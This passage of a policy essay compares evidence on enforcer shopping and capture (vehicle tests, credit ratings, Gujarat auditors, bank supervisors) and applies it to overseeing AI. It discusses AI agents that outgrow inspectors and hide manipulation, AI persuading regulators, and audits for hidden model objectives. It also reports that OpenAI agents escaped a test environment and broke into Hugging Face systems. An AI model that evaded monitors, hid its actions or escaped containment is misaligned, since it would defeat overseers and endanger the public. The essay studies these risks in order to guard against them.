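New York State lets private garages test cars for excess pollution. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 of these garages. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't attract customers by charging less. But most of them also repair cars, and satisfied customers may bring them repair business worth thousands of dollars a year. The owner of a polluting car wants it to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage tests it.

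Cars passed more often at garages with more competitors nearby. Leniency increased with each additional competitor up to the sixth, although the effect shrank as the number grew. New garages, which had few regular customers, were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition.

A high pass rate doesn't prove cheating, since garages in competitive areas might simply see cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues therefore compared cars whose results were easier and harder to manipulate. Cars built before 1996 take a tailpipe test, in which a mechanic can secretly substitute a cleaner car, while newer cars take a computerized test that is harder to manipulate. Using this sharp break in testing policy, they found that competition increased leniency significantly more for the older cars.

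In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found other signs of cheating. When a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. It is unlikely that so many cars became cleaner overnight. This shows that garages manipulate tests, but not that competition makes them do it. Nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, so something else about crowded markets could explain part of the pattern. The fixed price may matter too, because it leaves garages with fewer honest ways to compete.

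### A third rating agency

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default. They can't fine anyone, but many pension funds and other investors are allowed to hold only bonds with an "investment grade" rating, so a bad rating is costly. The company that issues a bond pays for its rating.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated this business, and many policymakers believed that more competition would improve ratings. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the median industry from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, could compare the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave under different degrees of competition.

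Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond prices less closely and predicted defaults less well. In one calculation, where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. A ratio of 1 would mean that the distinction was useless for predicting defaults.

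Moody's and S&P still rated more than 99.95% of the bonds that Fitch rated, so companies were not simply replacing the older agencies with a more lenient one. One explanation Becker and Milbourn offer is that competition makes a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects smaller profits in the future has less to lose from giving a flattering rating today. Moody's chief executive suggested in a 2007 memorandum that competition might penalize quality, according to *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014), but as the head of a dominant agency he had his own reasons to dislike competitors.

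The main objection is that Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have become less reliable anyway. Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default at least as well where Fitch was strong, which suggests that defaults there were not unusually hard to foresee. They also got similar results when they replaced Fitch's actual share with a forecast from its 1995 share, which later events could not have influenced. But Bae and colleagues reported in 2015 that the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings is sensitive to controls for industry characteristics. The credit-rating evidence is therefore less secure than the default figures suggest.

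Competition may also do less damage when someone supervises the competitors. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that DBRS, an agency that rates governments' debt, was relatively lenient as it tried to expand, but that stronger regulatory pressure made agencies less prone to inflate ratings.

Fitch's growth also changed which agencies had to agree. A leading bond index had counted a bond as investment grade only if both Moody's and S&P did. From July 2005 it used the middle of the three agencies' ratings, so approval from any two was enough. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a majority of three reviewers lets through more bad projects than two reviewers who must both approve. Adding a third reviewer can therefore weaken a check even if no reviewer lowers its standards.

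### Auditors whom the plant did not choose

An experiment in Gujarat, in western India, provides the best evidence on what happens when regulated firms can no longer choose their auditor. Since 1996, the state has required many heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year. The auditor reports to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which can fine the plant, close it or have its electricity cut off.

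The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors could lose their certification for false reports, and none could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the required measurements. The Board considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

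Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
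3. Technical staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated some readings at plants that still chose and paid their auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

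The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them, so the drop didn't come only from attracting honest auditors.

The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back on water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this effect, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

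The Board's response to violations probably explains this pattern. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the Board threatened to close it or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, the Board did so in over 70%. The auditors could only report violations, so honest reports seem to have reduced pollution mainly where a public enforcer was ready to punish it.

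Two years is also a short time for corruption to adapt. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the measurements might eventually start colluding with the auditors. A second checker helps only as long as it doesn't collude with the first, as in Laffont's models.

### Supervisors whom the bank cannot choose

Enforcers can differ in strictness even when the regulated cannot choose between them. American banks with a state licence have both a state supervisor and a federal one, which is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Under rules that followed a 1994 law, the state and federal supervisors take turns examining many of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and the banks cannot choose whose turn it is.

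*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this schedule to compare how the two supervisors rated the same bank between 1996 and 2010. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5. The rotation covered only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, and most were small. Because the calendar decided which supervisor came next, federal examiners did not systematically arrive when banks were in worse condition.

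Federal supervisors gave 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. Agarwal and colleagues describe them as downgrading banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, although 62 to 38 is closer to 1.6 times. State supervisors gave 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. During periods of federal supervision, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits and held more capital, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

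Banks that federal supervisors had rated more severely than state supervisors were more likely to end up in serious trouble, which suggests that the gap may not simply reflect excessive federal harshness. A gap one standard deviation larger was associated with a 40% higher chance of serious trouble. States with relatively lenient supervisors also had more bank failures. The fixed schedule makes the difference in ratings convincing, but it does not show that leniency caused the later failures.

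The explanation in *Inconsistent Regulators* changed as the work developed. An earlier draft (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) partly attributed state supervisors' leniency to capture by the industry, on thin evidence. Banks pay fees for examinations to state supervisors but not to the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, larger banks pay more, and state supervisors were especially lenient with large banks. The draft also found more leniency in states with more experienced examiners, who might have better job prospects in banking.

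The 2013 version found no support for what it called the corruption hypothesis. States with more experienced examiners now appeared less lenient, as did states whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance. General measures of corruption in a state did not predict how lenient its bank supervisors were. Local concerns and a lack of resources explained more of the leniency. When unemployment in a state was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50% larger. States that spent more of their budgets on training examiners had smaller gaps. The researchers kept this conclusion in their 2014 article.

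That weakens the case for capture but doesn't rule it out. State supervisors were still more lenient with large banks, which pay them higher fees but also employ more people and are harder to understand. Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence that the banks intended the leniency and helped bring it about, and neither version provides that evidence.

CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, had already objected in a letter to the researchers on March 15, 2012, that the draft presented no evidence of capture. The next version largely supported this objection. The letter also argued that state and federal examiners work together, so often neither is solely responsible for a rating. But cooperation should make ratings more similar, so it is a poor explanation for a consistent gap. The 2013 version also got the same result after excluding the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which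 the two supervisors examine jointly.

CSBS argued more convincingly that the harsher rating is not necessarily the right one. Examiners have to use judgment, and local officials may understand local conditions better. The letter added that none of the largest banks that taxpayers rescued in the financial crisis had ever counted as a "problem" bank, although they had federal supervisors. So federal supervisors' strictness with small banks doesn't show that they are strict with all banks.

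Banks can still shop for a supervisor in the longer run by changing their licence or location. Agarwal and colleagues found that more new banks opened in, or moved to, states with relatively lenient supervisors. They also describe how the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, after one of its federal supervisors had been scrutinizing its property appraisals and another had criticized a risky type of mortgage. A state supervisor who knows that a large bank could also switch may hesitate to downgrade it, even when the schedule requires the bank to accept the next examination.

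### Choice, payment and a second checker

These studies are often hard to compare because they mix the effects of the regulated party choosing its enforcer, the regulated party paying the enforcer, and someone else checking the same thing.

| Evidence | Who chooses | Who pays | Second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle testing | Car owners, with more or fewer garages nearby | Car owners throughout | Not studied |
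| Credit ratings | Bond issuers, with more or less competition | Bond issuers throughout | A third agency, which also competes for business |
| Gujarat | Plants, or a random draw | Plants, or a central pool | Added together with the other changes |
| Bank rotation | A fixed schedule | Banks pay the state but not the federal examiner | The two take turns |
| Banks before and after rotation | No planned change | No planned change | Federal check every year, then every other year |

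The vehicle study comes closest to isolating the effect of choice, because the price of a test and the person paying for it stay the same while the number of nearby garages varies. The credit-rating study gives the most direct evidence that adding another checker may not help if it depends on the same customers. But both studies compare places or industries that may differ in other ways.

The last row of the table shows the effect of a second supervisor most clearly. Before the rotation began, state and federal supervisors both oversaw a bank every year, so a lenient state examiner was less able to delay action. Agarwal and colleagues followed banks for two years before and after they switched to alternating examinations, and compared them with similar banks whose supervision had not changed. The banks that switched received better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less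 capital. If the stricter supervisor had previously determined how strictly a bank was treated, as the researchers assume, losing that supervisor's annual check made supervision more lenient.

In Gujarat, auditors whom plants had chosen and paid reported more accurately when a college had recently repeated measurements at one of their plants, apparently because they realized that somebody might check their work. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that a second checker can improve honesty even when the regulated party still chooses and pays the first one.

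The effect of payment is the hardest to isolate. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by the economists Günter Strobl and Han Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Of all the evidence, this comparison comes closest to testing payment alone, but a company that pays for a rating can usually also decide whether to buy another one.

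The Gujarat experiment has the strongest design, but it tested the new rules only as a package. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this rule mattered by itself, but the researchers introduced it for all the assigned auditors at once. They give good reasons to expect the rules to depend on each other. A lenient auditor can expect more work if the plant still chooses its auditor, even when a central pool pays. The plant can also bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checks the auditor's work.

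A country that required outside audits of the trading fleet would therefore do well to copy all of these measures. A public body would assign the auditor, a levy on all trading firms would cover the fee, and a second team would repeat some of the work without warning. That team should probably come from the foreign regulator. If home officials go easy on the firm because it employs many local people, as state supervisors seem to do with banks when unemployment is high, foreign officials have less reason to do the same.

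## Whether many enforcers can hold agents that outgrow each of them

Choosing auditors by lot and paying them from a common pool can keep them honest, but it does not help an honest auditor who cannot tell what the trading fleet is doing. Nearly all arguments for dividing authority concern enforcers that could stop a breach but might choose not to. When agents outgrow their enforcers, how much several enforcers can achieve together depends on how capable each still is.

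### Five inspectors and a cleverer fleet

Suppose five inspectors examine the fleet's trades independently, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a manipulation. All five miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one catches it about 83% of the time. The firm then upgrades its agents, and they hide manipulation so well that each inspector's chance falls to 1%. The probability that at least one inspector catches it is now 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

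| Chance that one inspector notices | Chance that five notice | Inspectors needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 17 |
| 1% | 5% | 178 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

After the upgrade, five inspectors still do almost five times as well as one, but each is so ineffective that together they achieve little. The upgrade also weakens every inspector at once, so it is a shared cause of failure even if they have no employer, budget or software in common.

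A low rate of detection may be tolerable if the fleet offends often. If each manipulation has an independent 5% chance of being discovered, inspectors have about an even chance of catching at least one in 14. But a fleet that has found a method the inspectors can't see may escape every time. Heavier fines can also compensate for low detection, up to a point. If a manipulation earns 10 million dollars, a fine of just over 12 million deters it when the chance of discovery is 83%, but at 5% the fine has to exceed 200 million. The firm may not have that much money, and a fine can't reverse a market crash that the manipulation causes.

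### When the work takes sixty experts

Some work requires a team of a minimum size. Suppose that judging a frontier system takes 60 experts, and the country has only 100. One body that hires them all can do the job, but if two bodies hire 50 each, neither can, however honest they are.

With the 20% chance of capture from the earlier examples, the single body is honest and competent 80% of the time, while the two bodies of 50 never stop anything. If the country trained 20 more experts, it could staff two full teams, and at least one would be honest 96% of the time. Splitting enforcement therefore helps when each body is still large enough to do the job, but it can leave no body able to do a job that needs a larger team.

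European AI regulation may be on the wrong side of such a threshold. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers and economists, spread over six units. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Member states are also building their own authorities, and a German draft law proposed 100 posts for the national body. The AI Office and the national authorities therefore compete for the same few specialists.

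Enforcers also compete with better-paying employers for technical staff. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical staff at the EU AI Office between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute. METR, a private organization that evaluates AI models, offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles. The European offices of leading AI companies pay $241,000 to $422,000 before any shares.

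METR had about 30 staff, who worked almost entirely on risks from AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI Office is overstretched, since it has to cover far more. It may also mean that a body dealing with one kind of risk needs fewer experts. A country with 100 experts could then staff three specialized bodies, but only one body would watch each risk, and a company could hide a risk by capturing the body that watches it.

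Enforcers could also share only the work that needs scale. Ostrom's team studied policing and found that metropolitan areas did better when a few crime laboratories served everybody, even where many departments patrolled the streets. Several regulators could likewise use one testing laboratory and decide separately what to do about its results. Anyone who captured the laboratory could mislead all of them, so it would need stronger protection than any single regulator.

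### Checks that assume comparable minds

More experts may not help if the agents reason in ways no human can follow. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Citizens can follow a judge's reasons, and legislators can tell whether an agency has done its job, because they think in broadly the same way.

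Rost uses central banks to show what this similarity makes possible. Central bankers know more about money than the legislators who oversee them, but legislators have three ways to hold them to account. The bank publishes its decisions, its governor has to answer questions, and politicians can eventually replace the governor. Because a weakness in one check doesn't weaken the others, questioning may still work if the published minutes are obscure, and legislators can still choose somebody else if the governor's answers are evasive.

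An agent far more capable than its overseers would weaken all three checks at once, so having three would give little more protection than having one. Each check depends on officials being able to evaluate what the agent has done. Without that ability, they could not make sense of its records, judge its explanations or know whether it deserved a penalty.

Rost distinguishes between reasoning that is hidden and reasoning that people couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. In 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges use a commercial program that predicts reoffending, although its developer kept the method secret. The program was a simple statistical model, so disclosing the method would have solved the problem. Better tools for reading AI models might solve it for some agents too, but they would not help with reasoning that people couldn't follow.

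The paper is mainly about an AI system with authority to govern, not one that enforcers police, but Rost extends the argument to oversight in general, wherever the gap in ability grows faster than the tools for understanding the system. One weakness is that Rost calls a gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the checks to work, so the checks fail partly by definition. The more useful claim is that checks that look separate can depend on the same ability, though this leaves open whether some checks can work without it.

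### How weaker parties restrain stronger ones

People often restrain others whom they don't fully understand, and several of Rost's examples show how. Roman dictators had enormous power in an emergency, but only for six months, a limit that anyone could check. Bright-line rules like this replace a hard judgment with an easy one. An inspector who can't interpret the fleet's strategy can still see whether it holds more than a fixed number of shares.

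Such a rule stops only what its drafters foresaw, and a capable agent may do the same harm without breaking it. Somebody also has to enforce the rule. Rost attributes the dictators' restraint partly to a community that expected them to give up power and could punish those who didn't, and notes that emergency powers have tended to expand where such conditions weakened.

Controlling something the stronger party needs can be more effective than having a right to object. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed EU regulation on the right to collective action, which was enough to force the European Commission to reconsider the proposal but not to block it. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support in the Council, where the member states' governments vote and whose consent was required.

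The exchange has similar power over the trading fleet, because it can cut off access without understanding the trades. Division can help even enforcers whom the fleet has completely outgrown. Suppose five reviewers understand so little that each independently approves half of all applications, whether the fleet is safe or dangerous. If all five must agree, only about 3% of fleets of either kind get a licence. The public is protected from most dangerous fleets but gives up nearly all the benefits of the technology.

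This drawback creates pressure to relax the control. Rost expects legislatures to give more and more authority to an AI system that performs well, through a series of legitimate decisions. An exchange that earns fees from the fleet has a similar reason to keep raising the fleet's limits. Controlling resources also fails if the agent can get what it needs elsewhere.

Enforcers can also combine evidence that is too weak to convince any of them alone. Suppose manipulation leaves a trace of half a standard deviation in each of 25 markets, and ordinary variation is independent across markets. Twenty-five inspectors each study one market and set their standards so that an innocent fleet has a 5% chance of setting off at least one alarm among them. They catch the manipulation about 20% of the time. If they pool their records and apply the same 5% limit to the total, they catch it about 80% of the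 time, because the random variation largely cancels out.

This advantage comes from sharing records, so inspectors can all receive the exchange's data and still reach their own conclusions about whether to act. That independence preserves the obstacle to bribery in Laffont's models. But pooling records doesn't help inspectors detect anything the fleet does without leaving a trace.

These examples are encouraging, but the real ones all involve people restraining other people. They show that an enforcer doesn't need to match the ability of those it polices, though they don't show how large the gap can become before an agent gets around the limits or talks somebody into lifting them.

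### Capture by argument

Persuasion can capture an enforcer without money, a job offer or a secret agreement. An official who changes her mind after a good argument has not been corrupted, and an enforcer that never listened would make worse decisions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The danger for an enforcer is an argument that convinces it equally well whether or not the argument is true.

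The strongest evidence of AI's ability to persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human without being told which, and rated it again. Some of the human partners were debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

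| Human persuaders | Opinion change they produced, in points | AI's advantage over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The changes are measured against people who had chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

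AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

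A field experiment found a much smaller effect when the persuasion was hidden in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

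Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. That is less reassuring for a licensing office, which has to read a firm's application and usually hears its reply to objections. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, although every political campaign and intelligence agency could use it. Persuasion of a regulator may be harder to detect, though, because a firm's discussions with a regulator are less public than an election campaign and may leave few traces for researchers.

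These experiments didn't test officials deciding cases, who know more than most survey participants and have more reason to be careful. Knowledge seems to help people resist persuasion a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

### Could one argument sway every enforcer?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 groups of people studied, so its success did not depend on an unusually gullible audience. But only 48% of the people who began by opposing the proposal supported it after talking to AI, though that was more than the 24–34% who did after talking to the various groups of humans.

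Those figures can illustrate how having several enforcers might help. Suppose five officials oppose a licence for a dangerous fleet, and the firm's AI has an independent 48% chance of persuading each one. If the licence needs all five, the firm succeeds 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵). If it needs three of the five, the firm succeeds 46% of the time. Requiring joint consent for permissions therefore protects against persuasion much as it does against bribery.

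The protection shrinks if the firm can keep trying. With three attempts at each official, all equally likely to work, it would win over all five about 47% of the time. This probably exaggerates the danger, since people who resist once are likely to be harder to persuade later. But assuming that the officials decide independently understates the danger. If the firm's argument rests on a false claim about the fleet that none of them can check, it may persuade them all for the same reason.

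Enforcers can make persuasion harder by limiting live exchanges and the length of submissions. This would take away the speed and volume that gave AI its advantage, although the AI would still argue as well as a very good human lobbyist. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a regulator could also confirm important licences after a delay, with no contact from the firm in between. But a few months is a long wait for a useful product.

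The evidence on warnings is mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning offered some protection in two studies with 3,208 people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that showing people the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues, while a simple label did little. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI system would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory didn't detectably weaken its effect. A regulator might therefore require a firm to reveal the instructions it gave its AI, but should also have somebody check the AI's claims.

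### Enforcers with AI of their own

The most direct solution to all these problems is to give the enforcers AI as capable as the firm's. An inspector's AI could read every trade, check the claims in an application and argue the other side. If it raised each inspector's chance of noticing a manipulation from 1% back to 30%, five inspectors would again catch 83% of manipulations, provided their systems missed manipulations independently. If all five systems always reached the same verdict, the inspectors would catch only 30%.

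The inspector's AI may not need to be quite as capable as the fleet. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors partly oversaw stronger models, and checking a trade against the exchange's records can be easier than devising it. But the fleet has information about its own actions that the inspector's AI has to uncover.

How much access an auditor needs depends on what it is looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits while varying three resources: how far the auditor could see inside a model, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity its auditing tool had. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than seeing inside the model for measuring whether it treated two groups differently. Seeing inside was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to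 a different input. It also helped detect lies by language models, although seeing one layer of the model's internal activity gave most of the benefit. Most of these tests used small models built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a frontier system.

They also cite an exercise in which four teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Three teams could study the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send queries and failed. An outside enforcer's access is often closer to the fourth team's. After OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that they had to keep to seven agreed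 questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

Money is a further obstacle. Powerful AI still needs specialists to direct it and a great deal of computing power. The UK AI Security Institute has priority access to national supercomputers, but Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the EU's AI Office would get the computing power it needs. Commercial cloud services could also be a security risk when evaluators handle sensitive data. Dividing the budget and the experts among several enforcers could leave each with too little computing power and too few people.

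Independence from the developer may be the hardest condition to meet. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), only two states produce frontier AI, and no other state is credibly on the way to developing its own. The foreign regulator overseeing the trading fleet would probably have to rent its AI from a company abroad, perhaps the one that built the fleet. American developers have little commercial reason to cut off foreign users, who provide a growing share of their revenue, but *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that a government directive overrode such commercial preferences in June 2026.

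A supplier can influence the enforcer without withdrawing its AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a dispute have equally persuasive AI, the companies that build it can decide which positions it will argue for. If an inspector's AI argued slightly less well whenever its developer was under investigation, the change would be hard to detect, particularly for officials who relied on the AI because they could no longer judge the arguments themselves. Renting from a competitor would reduce that conflict of interest. Running a model with publicly available weights on the regulator's own computers would stop the developer from changing it or switching it off, but the regulator might have to accept a less capable system.

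## How authority over AI was divided in late 2026, and whether it checks anyone

A regulator that rents its AI from a developer depends on a company it may have to police. In late 2026, many of the bodies that monitored frontier AI developers similarly depended on those companies to hire them, give them access or answer their questions. The table lists the main bodies in the United States and the European Union.

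| Body | Inspect | Publish | Punish | Halt | Who appoints and pays it | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own safety team | Yes | If the company agrees | No | If management agrees | The company | The company |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | Yes, by contract | Reports to the company's board | No | No | The company | The company |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Yes, after redactions | No | No | Their own organizations, at the company's invitation | The company, on redactions |
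| Federal review before release | If the company volunteers | Its rules are secret | No | No | The president's officials | The president |
| Commerce Department, using export controls | To a limited extent | Yes | Yes | Yes, by cutting off foreigners | The president | The president, courts, Congress |
| Federal Trade Commission | Can demand documents | Yes | Mostly through courts or settlements | Through a court | The president | The president, courts |
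| State attorneys general | Can demand documents | Yes | Through a court | Through a court | State voters | Courts, or Congress by overriding state law |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the EU | The European Commission | The Commission, EU courts |
| EU national authorities | Yes, for most AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes, in their own country | National governments | National courts |

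The outsiders with the closest view of a model, the auditors and embedded evaluators, have no power to punish its developer or stop it.

### The White House Accord

President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

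The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes four layers of control in the one-page accord. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use. An internal team should make sure this monitoring works, and an external auditor should assess it independently. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from both.

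The Accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord had no deadlines until December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies then agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also hires its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

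The companies agreed these dates with a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is the director of national intelligence, and one of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who also heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, reports that the FTC had quietly opened an investigation into several of the signatories weeks before the Accord. Ferguson attended the signing, revealed the investigation the next morning and joined the task force days later. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss Ferguson at will, so the Accord and the investigation both depend on the president.

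Shortly before the signing, Trump threatened to use the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against companies that tried to slow AI development. The Accord allows the companies to meet regularly about safety standards. Austin suspects that this lets the administration approve cooperation it likes while still being able to use antitrust law against cooperation that slows the companies down. If that is right, a federal enforcer could punish a company for being too careful.

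OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on FINRA, the American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body. Austin objects that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the AI companies' version has no such overseer.

### A secret review and a sudden halt

The federal government also reviews models before release. An executive order of June 2, 2026, called for a framework under which companies could submit a model up to 30 days before publishing it. The order says this is not a licensing requirement. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House showed companies a draft in August but did not plan to publish it. In September, advocates asked the president to release the framework (*Coalition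 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While it stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer has applied it or been lenient with a company.

Ten days after the June order, the administration stopped two models without a licensing law. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models, from every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and by that night Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the department relied on a 2018 law that allows it to place interim controls on emerging technologies.

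The order reportedly came after Amazon described a way around the models' safeguards (RANE, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that rival models without such controls could produce similar results. Commerce withdrew the restrictions on June 30, after a standoff that Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) put at 18 days.

Supporters of a single strong enforcer could cite this speed, which no court or commission would have matched. But the letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic had reason to suspect a reprisal. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and in March the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who had publicly attacked Anthropic, later became another vice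 chair of the task force.

Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the same administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order targeted Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. If a former insider can't tell, the voters whom Chief Justice Roberts expects to hold the president accountable will find it hard to do so for this decision. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

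### Three state laws and the attempts to override them

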